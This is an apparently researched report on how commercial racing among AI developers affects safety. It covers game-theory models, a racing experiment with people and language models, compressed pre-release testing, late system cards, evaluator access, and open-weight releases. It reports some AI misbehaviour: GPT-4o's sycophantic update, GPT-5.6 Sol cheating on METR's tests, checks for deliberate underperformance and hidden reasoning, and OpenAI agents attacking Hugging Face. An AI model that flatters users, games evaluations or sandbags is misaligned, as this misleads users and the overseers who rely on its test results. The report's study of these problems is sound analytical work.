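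In the Armstrong model, frequent changes of leader suggest that the lead, Δ, is small, which makes the leader less safe. But if losing a race does a developer little harm because another begins straight away, e is small too, which makes the leader safer. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of Δ to e, so short leads alone are not enough to predict a race to the bottom.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit every racer equally cancels out of each one's decision about whether to move first, so fear of it deters nobody. This would be right if a developer's choices could not affect the danger. In the Armstrong model they can, because the danger depends on the winner's precautions. Only fear of disaster stops the runner-up in that model from undercutting a leader at Δ/e. If teams cared only about who won, they would all cut their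 safety to zero.

### Does safety work cost speed?

The Armstrong model subtracts every unit of safety from a team's score. Some real precautions work this way. Testing a finished model, for example, delays its sale, although we need evidence from the companies to tell how much competition has shortened that testing. But a better product can also be safer, as o1-preview was compared with GPT-4o.

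Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote, also point to the commercial costs of a harmful release, such as lost customers and lawsuits. They argue that drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, generally avoid a race to the bottom because liability, regulation and customers' choices make them bear much of the cost of an unsafe product.

They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. A buyer can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company also cannot pay for damage worth more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage the largest risks.

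Safety work can also encourage developers to move faster by making speed seem less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, when every developer must devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety instead of 5, the developers raise the share they give to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the new rule allows. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent, but by less than it would have if they had kept to their old speed.

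### When rivals are likelier to cooperate

Companies that compete on everything else can still cooperate on safety if each keeps up its precautions because it expects the others to do the same. The invented payoffs below illustrate what Askell and colleagues think this cooperation depends on. Each number is what one developer expects to gain.

| | Rival keeps up safety work | Rival cuts it |
|---|---|---|
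| Developer keeps up safety work | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cuts it | 4 | 1 |

Each developer does better by cutting safety work whatever its rival does, even though both would get 3 if neither cut and only 1 if both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that lawsuits reduce the payoff from cutting alone from 4 to 2. Keeping up safety work becomes the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If a developer that keeps up safety work while its rival cuts also gets 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold falls to one third.

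The paper gives five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust their rivals, gain less from cutting safety work alone, lose less if a rival cuts it and they don't, gain more when everyone is careful, and face a worse outcome when nobody is. Repeated dealings also help, because developers can build trust and retaliate against a rival that breaks it. Close competition makes cooperation harder, since a small cut in safety may then be enough to take the lead.

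*Against racing to AGI* rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race. It questions the size of the prize and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that cuts safety would seldom get the payoff of 4 in the table, because its rival would soon cut safety too, leaving both with 1.

Bova and colleagues study the windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits, as a way of shrinking the prize. The clause lowers the effective enmity in the Armstrong model. When Δ is 0.2 and e is 1, promising to donate half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Safety rises only to 0.32 if the teams regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. All the competitors would have to sign, and they would have to trust the winner, which might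 by then be powerful enough to break its promise.

### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to this kind of pressure. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

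Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing everything they had earned in the game, but the risk applied only to players who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

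The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

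The rules of the game may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race, the average length, a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who does the same ends up with 59 units, including half the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against that opponent takes the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, for an expected 99 units. One Unsafe choice therefore had a high expected payoff in every group. If both players always chose Unsafe under the 90 per cent maximum, each could expect only about 7 units.

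After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who were level with their rival and whose own last choice was Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 per cent. Players also chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, but this result is less secure because it was barely significant in the fullest analysis and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice.

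These results are weak evidence that cuts in safety spread from one competitor to another. The researchers found the patterns by exploring the data, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the disaster in the Armstrong model is shared, so the experiment did not test whether people would hold back to protect others.

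### Language models as players

In August 2026, a larger group that included both researchers repeated the game with language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
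| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages could play very differently. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns, human games appeared in all of them, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but more than half of its games fitted none of the patterns. The clearest pattern among humans was the influence of a rival's last move, but that influence was weak or reversed in several models.

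It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with neutral letters could also change a model's choices, although the rules stayed the same.

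Adding competitors had no consistent effect in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led. The pattern reversed when the instructions described its company's executive as tolerant of risk. Pham and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results give little reason to expect a language model to behave like a human player, let alone like the managers of a frontier developer.

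### The "race to the top"

Anthropic says competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can show that responsible practices are workable, then use market pressure to spread them. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media. He also says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission.

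If this is right, some safety work raises a developer's score in the race instead of lowering it. At least one practice has spread between developers. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees', and OpenAI followed. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Amodei's account of recruitment comes from an interested party, and job candidates and customers can reward only the practices they know about. Amodei accepts that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution.

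Zvi objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, because setting an example from the front also means racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which encourages its rivals to race there too. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the improvement in rivals' practices doesn't justify the extra speed. He also argues that a company could set the same example from second place, and says Amodei admits this. He thinks the apparent effect on recruitment may be misleading too, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their choice.

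The Armstrong model helps show where the two men disagree. Suppose a leader is 0.6 ahead of its nearest rival and e, which measures how much each developer minds losing, is 1. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6. Now a new developer enters, 0.2 behind the leader. If it minds losing as much as the others do, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, however good the newcomer's intentions. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but the calculation also works for each rival separately. A newcomer with an e of 0.2 would not cut safety to overtake even a completely safe leader, so the leader could stay at 0.6.

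A careful company can therefore join the race without making it more dangerous, as long as its rivals believe it would rather lose than cut safety. Anthropic gave OpenAI little reason to believe this when it reportedly wanted to respond to Astra with a new model, only days after Amodei had called for a slower pace.

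## Has competition shortened safety testing?

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper did not name them, but TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers.

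The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days for o3 and described the newer work as less thorough and short of resources. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so its testing would have begun around September 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and Google's managers declared their "code red". The article's sources said that by 2025 OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

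Some dangerous capabilities take time to find. Windows Central reported that, according to a person familiar with GPT-4's testing, the tests turned up dangerous capabilities two months into the process. Testers with only a few days might have missed them. But testers of a later model would already know what GPT-4 could do and where to look, so they might not need two months.

The Financial Times' sources also criticised OpenAI's methods. Experts can retrain a copy of a model on specialised data, for example about biological weapons, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during development.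 A former technical employee called this bad practice because customers then receive a version that nobody has tested.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, partly by automating tests. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required the retraining tests. When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework.

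OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini supports part of the story. The non-profit METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models for 15 days, and OpenAI also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates. Fifteen days is longer than "just days" suggests but far shorter than six months, and other testers may have had less time than METR.

A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI kept safety procedures so separate that staff could hardly tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. The eight sources could therefore have described their own deadlines accurately without knowing how long OpenAI tested o3 as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke under his own name. He told the newspaper that companies had no legal duty to tell the public what their models could do and that they were "all in a rush", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety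 tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. But he had left OpenAI in 2024, so he did not witness o3's testing.

### One week for GPT-4o

The evidence about GPT-4o is firmer because an OpenAI representative confirmed the main fact. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a May launch date. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of them said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. An unnamed representative of the team that ran the tests confirmed that they took a week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them.

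The representative had anticipated the problem. In April, he and the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and put human evaluators in several cities on standby, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to study them.

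This was a real precaution, but under the plan a bad result would have led OpenAI to release a different version on the same schedule. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams and promised more time in future.

Two former OpenAI employees criticised the company publicly. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on risks from far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before GPT-4o was tested.

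Neither the three sources nor the representative blamed a competitor. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, which suggests that its leaders chose the date with Google in mind. If so, competition shortened the tests indirectly, by leading OpenAI to set a launch date before the model was finished.

### An update that flattered its users

A year later, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had passed its tests. The company had rolled out the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company decided to release the update.

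In post-training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, some expert testers who had talked to the new version said that it "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it. The results of those tests were generally good, and in a trial with a small share of ChatGPT's users, people also seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and launched it, a decision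 it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's account mentions neither a deadline nor a competitor, and running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good results. Competition may still have had some influence, because a company competing for users has a reason to trust evidence that users like its product. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if trial users are happy.

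### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders cannot use a system card to check a developer's claims about its testing until the developer publishes the card. The dates below come from the companies' own publications.

| Model | Release | System card | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024, 12 weeks later | The card was forthcoming |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025, about three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
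| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None at release, and none planned | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

The explanations for the three 2025 models come from Tulsee Doshi, who ran product development for Gemini; Shaokyi Amdo, an OpenAI spokesperson; and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI. Doshi and Amdo spoke to the news site TechCrunch, and Hendrycks posted his explanation on X.

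Google's explanation is the weakest of these because people outside the company could already use the model, whatever Google called the release. OpenAI's is more reasonable. It had more capable models than GPT-4.1, and in its account of the sycophantic update, it said it publishes system cards for "big new launches". But OpenAI also concluded in that account that no launch is really small. Hendrycks' statement answers the charge that xAI had not tested Grok 4, but does not explain why xAI took six weeks to publish the results.

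Some of the outside testing of GPT-4o was late, as was its system card. According to the card, METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did their work after OpenAI had released the text version. A late card alone does not prove that the tests were late, because a company may finish testing on time and write up the results afterwards.

### How much outside evaluators could see

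Outside evaluators can describe the conditions of their own tests, although they usually need the developer's permission to publish details. The table combines METR's reports with the system cards for o3 and GPT-5. It also includes SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, because the GPT-5 card gives dates for the versions SecureBio tested.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Version tested | What the evaluator lacked or could not check |
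|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | Most internal test results; apparently the models' hidden reasoning |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apollo Research | Not given | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Apparently the models' hidden reasoning |
| o3 and o4-mini | UK AI Security Institute | Not given | Early access versions | The finished safeguards, having received an early version |
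| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Not given in its summary | Version with reasoning that METR could review | Relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist |
| GPT-5 | SecureBio | At most 25 days | Versions dated 13 and 26 July | Had at most 12 days with the version that does not refuse requests |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, the second of them final | The truth of OpenAI's assurances; reasoning in most test runs |
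| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | Final version, with its full reasoning | The internal systems needed to rule out hidden misbehaviour |

The limits for SecureBio are the number of days from the version dates in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card to the launch on 7 August 2025. They assume that those dates show when OpenAI made each version.

METR's access improved considerably in fourteen months, though its testing time did not clearly increase. With o3, METR could check only the model's outputs for signs of deliberate underperformance, which might not show there. With GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits this review with showing that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. By June 2026, METR had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI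 (METR, 2026).

A two-week test can leave much less than two weeks for useful work, as happened when METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to METR's log, it received a first version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November. METR's published results all date from after the warning, except where it clearly refers to the early version.

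METR also based its assessment on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide misaligned reasoning. It received the most important answers five days after it asked, and did not verify them independently. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to approve the report before METR published it. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

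Government evaluators have described similar limits. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 before its full release and called their findings preliminary and only a partial assessment of what the model could do.

### Could testing have become shorter without rivals?

The six months of testing for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 may not be comparable, because the first figure seems to cover the whole testing period and the second covers the time given to particular testers. A fair comparison would use the same group of testers doing the same kind of test. Even then, testing time could have fallen for reasons other than competition.

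OpenAI gave automation as the reason for its shorter testing, and METR's work shows how much human review automation can save. While evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had an AI system check 385 test runs for cheating. The system flagged 27 of them, about 7 per cent. People had to read only those, and they found that 14 were real cases of cheating. The same system had caught 95 per cent of earlier examples that METR already knew to be cheating.

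Automated tests can also cover more than before. For GPT-5, OpenAI increased its simulated network attacks from two scenarios to five and ran the easier ones 30 times each instead of 16. GPT-4o had only its one-page table at launch, while the card for GPT-5 gives detailed results from two outside groups, SecureBio and Pattern Labs. A developer that publishes a longer card has reported more tests, but it may not have had time to act on the results.

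An update may also need less testing if it changes little. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a small, low-risk improvement over GPT-5. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did so on tasks that take about 2 hours 42 minutes. Developers now release models much more often than in 2023, so each release should add less on average. However, an update can cause problems that have little to do with greater capability, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o did.

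More capable models can also make testing slower. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could not decide how to count these attempts without changing the result beyond recognition:

| How METR counted cheating | Length of task completed half the time |
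|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. Running the same tasks for another month would not have helped much, because METR needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on, and those take time to build in advance.

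### How to measure the effect of rivals

To separate competition from these other causes, a researcher would need to compare similar releases by the same developer, some close to a rival's launch and some not. Ideally, the researcher would also know how much testing the developer had planned before it learned of the rival's launch.

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans 30 days of testing for each of two similar updates. While the first is being tested, a rival unexpectedly releases a better model, and the developer stops after 18 days. No rival launch interrupts the second, which gets 27 days. Since the second update also fell 3 days short of the plan, 3 of the 12 days lost from the first probably have an ordinary cause, such as faster tests. The other 9 are an estimate of the launch's effect. One pair could differ by chance, so a researcher would need many. The researcher would also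 need to check whether the developer dropped tests or completed the same ones sooner, and whether the updates with less testing caused more trouble after release.

No study of this kind appears to exist. Developers rarely publish the date testing began, let alone the date they first planned to finish, and METR's log covers only one evaluator and one model.

Comparing companies with each other is easier but less informative. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other four did no better. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on AI research and development.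 All nine companies face strong competition, so competition alone cannot explain the wide range of grades. Companies that are behind may cut more testing to catch up, but they may also have less money for testing or care less about it.

The GPT-4o launch is so far the best evidence that commercial pressure has shortened testing at least once, because both the safety team's critics and its representative said the testing was compressed to meet a launch date. The case for a wider decline depends mostly on the Financial Times' eight sources. They were in a position to know about their own work, and the 15 days reported in the o3 system card make their account more believable. But neither their account nor the card shows how much longer OpenAI would have tested without competition from Google, Meta or xAI.

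### Testing in late 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was ahead of the other companies in the Future of Life Institute's assessment of risk testing, though its grade was only a C+. It ran a broader set of tests and worked with outside evaluators. However, it had been assessing the risks of using a model internally after staff were already using it widely, and the reviewers recommended that it do so beforehand.

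In July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI said it paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited use. A few weeks of internal use can therefore reveal failures that pre-release tests miss, but only if the developer limits what the model can do in the meantime.

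METR has begun to examine companies as well as individual releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning, and none had the right to approve the public report. METR's later study of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. Assessments like these do not have to fit between the end of training and a launch date, so a rival's announcement puts less pressure on them.

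Outside evaluators still depend on the companies' goodwill. In the February and March exercise, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove its own confidential information from the report. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to its conclusions, partly to keep good working relationships with the companies.

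The tests also have gaps that more time alone would not close. In a research paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that developers rely too heavily on single prompts and on counting how often a model refuses. The company gave the example of a user planning a romance scam, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The user says that a recently widowed relative wants to meet someone financially secure, then asks a series of questions that each look harmless. A model could answer each question acceptably when tested on it alone and still help with the fraud over the whole conversation.

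A high refusal rate can also be misleading, because a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all would score well but fail a person who needed sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore recommends testing for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. In its own tests, one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers, and one inappropriate answer anywhere in the conversation counts as a failure.

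These simulated conversations can run quickly and in large numbers, and another AI model can grade them. But Anthropic warns that AI graders may overlook harmful details, prefer long answers or favour models from their own developer. A grader might pass an answer because it opens with a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic also wants psychologists, biologists and other specialists to help define what a harmful answer is in their field. More computing power can finish the conversations sooner but cannot speed up the specialists' work, so a developer would need to involve them well before setting a launch date.

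## What changes when a model's weights are published?

When GPT-4o began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version within days. It could do this because it controlled every computer the model ran on. If OpenAI had published the weights, people could have kept using the faulty version.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a summer 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, filter requests and strengthen its safeguards when people find weaknesses. A developer that publishes the weights cannot do any of this for copies on other people's machines. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but someone who has the weights can often undo that with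 further training.

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers. But anyone with the hardware can avoid this monitoring by running a private copy.

Pre-release evaluation is therefore harder for an open model. If a closed model is dangerous only without its safeguards, the developer may be able to release it with them. The developer of an open model has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, and that some may later retrain the model or connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested.

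### What Meta tested before releasing Llama 3.1

Before publishing the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta ran two studies of "uplift", meaning how much more attackers can do with a model than with the internet alone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes both studies.

For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. They first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with help from the 405B model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

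Everyone used the model in the second stage, so its effect is hard to separate from practice or from small differences between the two challenges. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. If half of the 31 novices completed a step without the model, about three quarters would have had to complete it with the model for the improvement to be statistically significant in a simple test that treats the stages as separate samples.

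Meta also tested whether the 405B model could carry out a simulated ransomware attack on its own. In 23 attempts, it identified services running on the network but never broke into the target machine.

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no relevant training and others had a moderate amount. Some used only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and hundreds of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans on four stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to delivery. Teams with Llama 3 did not perform significantly better than those with only the internet, either overall or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B models and of the chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such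 weapons.

Meta had run a preliminary study to check that its sample would be large enough, though the paper does not give the number of teams. The main study measured written planning, which is only part of what an attacker needs. A model might improve a six-hour plan very little but help more over months of practical work, or it might help more with the plan than with the practical work.

For an open release, the larger gap is that neither study, as described, used a copy of the model retrained for attacks. Meta's red team also concentrated on attacks through prompts. Meta published a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, which reduced violations of Meta's safety rules by an average of 65 per cent in Meta's own tests. The filter is useful to a company building a legitimate product, but someone planning harm can leave it out.

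A year later, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, OpenAI ran the harder test by retraining the larger model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. It reported that even this version stayed below the High threshold in its safety framework. That result is better evidence about an open model than a test with the safeguards left on, although it depends on how well OpenAI's staff did the retraining.

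### Why Meta gave its models away, then stopped

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the business case for publishing model weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving the models away would not undercut its revenue. Apple's control over phones had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. If Llama became the industry standard, other companies would improve the software and hardware around it, and Meta would benefit. He also expected competition to be so intense that Meta would lose little advantage by giving away any one model. Leads of a few weeks on Epoch's index are consistent with that expectation.

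He also made a political case, writing in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Most of Meta's rivals, unlike Meta, had a commercial reason to keep their models closed. Fortune explains that publishing a powerful model lets competitors copy it, adapt it and turn the developer's main product into a cheap commodity.

Publishing weights worked best for Meta while its models were good. Fortune (2024) reported that Llama 3 had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy. But Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and its test scores were disputed.

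That July, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that very advanced AI would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The following April, Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Safety may have been part of the reason, but Meta had also formed an expensive new research team and had more to lose by giving rivals its results.

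Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a computer with a single graphics card. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models" now that its new AI division was "up and running". This suggests that Meta's closed period had as much to do with rebuilding its research as with danger.

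Competition with China was another reason. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Chinese start-ups led in open models and that Zuckerberg blamed this partly on American restrictions on training data, which he wanted eased. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also warned, in the essay he published that day, that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead.

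On 15 October, Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. It also encourages developers to train the model further for their own purposes, which could weaken the effect of the safety training. Meta published a model card with the weights but said the full evaluation report would follow. If outside experts find a mistake in that report, Meta cannot recall the published weights, though it can correct its next release.

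Meta had promised in August to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and it released the weights at least nine weeks later. A developer can use such a delay to see how people misuse the closed version before it publishes the weights, which is the closest an open model can come to a staged release. Meta did not give this as its reason for waiting.

Meta still generally keeps its most advanced models closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, without publishing its weights. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. But Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that competitors could be creating a danger by keeping their most powerful models secret.

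### Do open weights spread power?

Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss. Open weights reduce some of a developer's power over its users. A hospital or a government that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data private, and the developer cannot change that copy, raise its price or withdraw it.

However, running the largest models takes money and skill. Muse Spark Open needs two high-end Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, and CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open models at scale can require considerable computing resources and expertise. People without these can pay a hosting company, and they still have several to choose from. But as long as the strongest models stay closed, their developers keep whatever power comes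 from being months ahead.

The benefit to safety research is more straightforward. Some experiments, such as those that study what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, require direct access to a model's parameters. AISI says its Model Transparency team relies on open models for some of its work. Outside researchers can also repeat each other's experiments on the same unchanged model, which is difficult when a developer updates or retires a closed one.

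Defenders sometimes need a model without a closed developer's restrictions, too. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defence, because the safeguards meant to stop attackers from using closed models also restricted defensive work.

### How DeepSeek put pressure on OpenAI

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed close to the full o1 on several benchmarks. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors questioned whether developers would need so many of them.

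Sam Altman called the new competitor invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is direct evidence that a rival's release can change a developer's schedule, but it does not show that OpenAI shortened its testing. The first model to follow, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, as already planned. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman had said that OpenAI had finished o3-mini after outside safety testing and would ship it in about two weeks.

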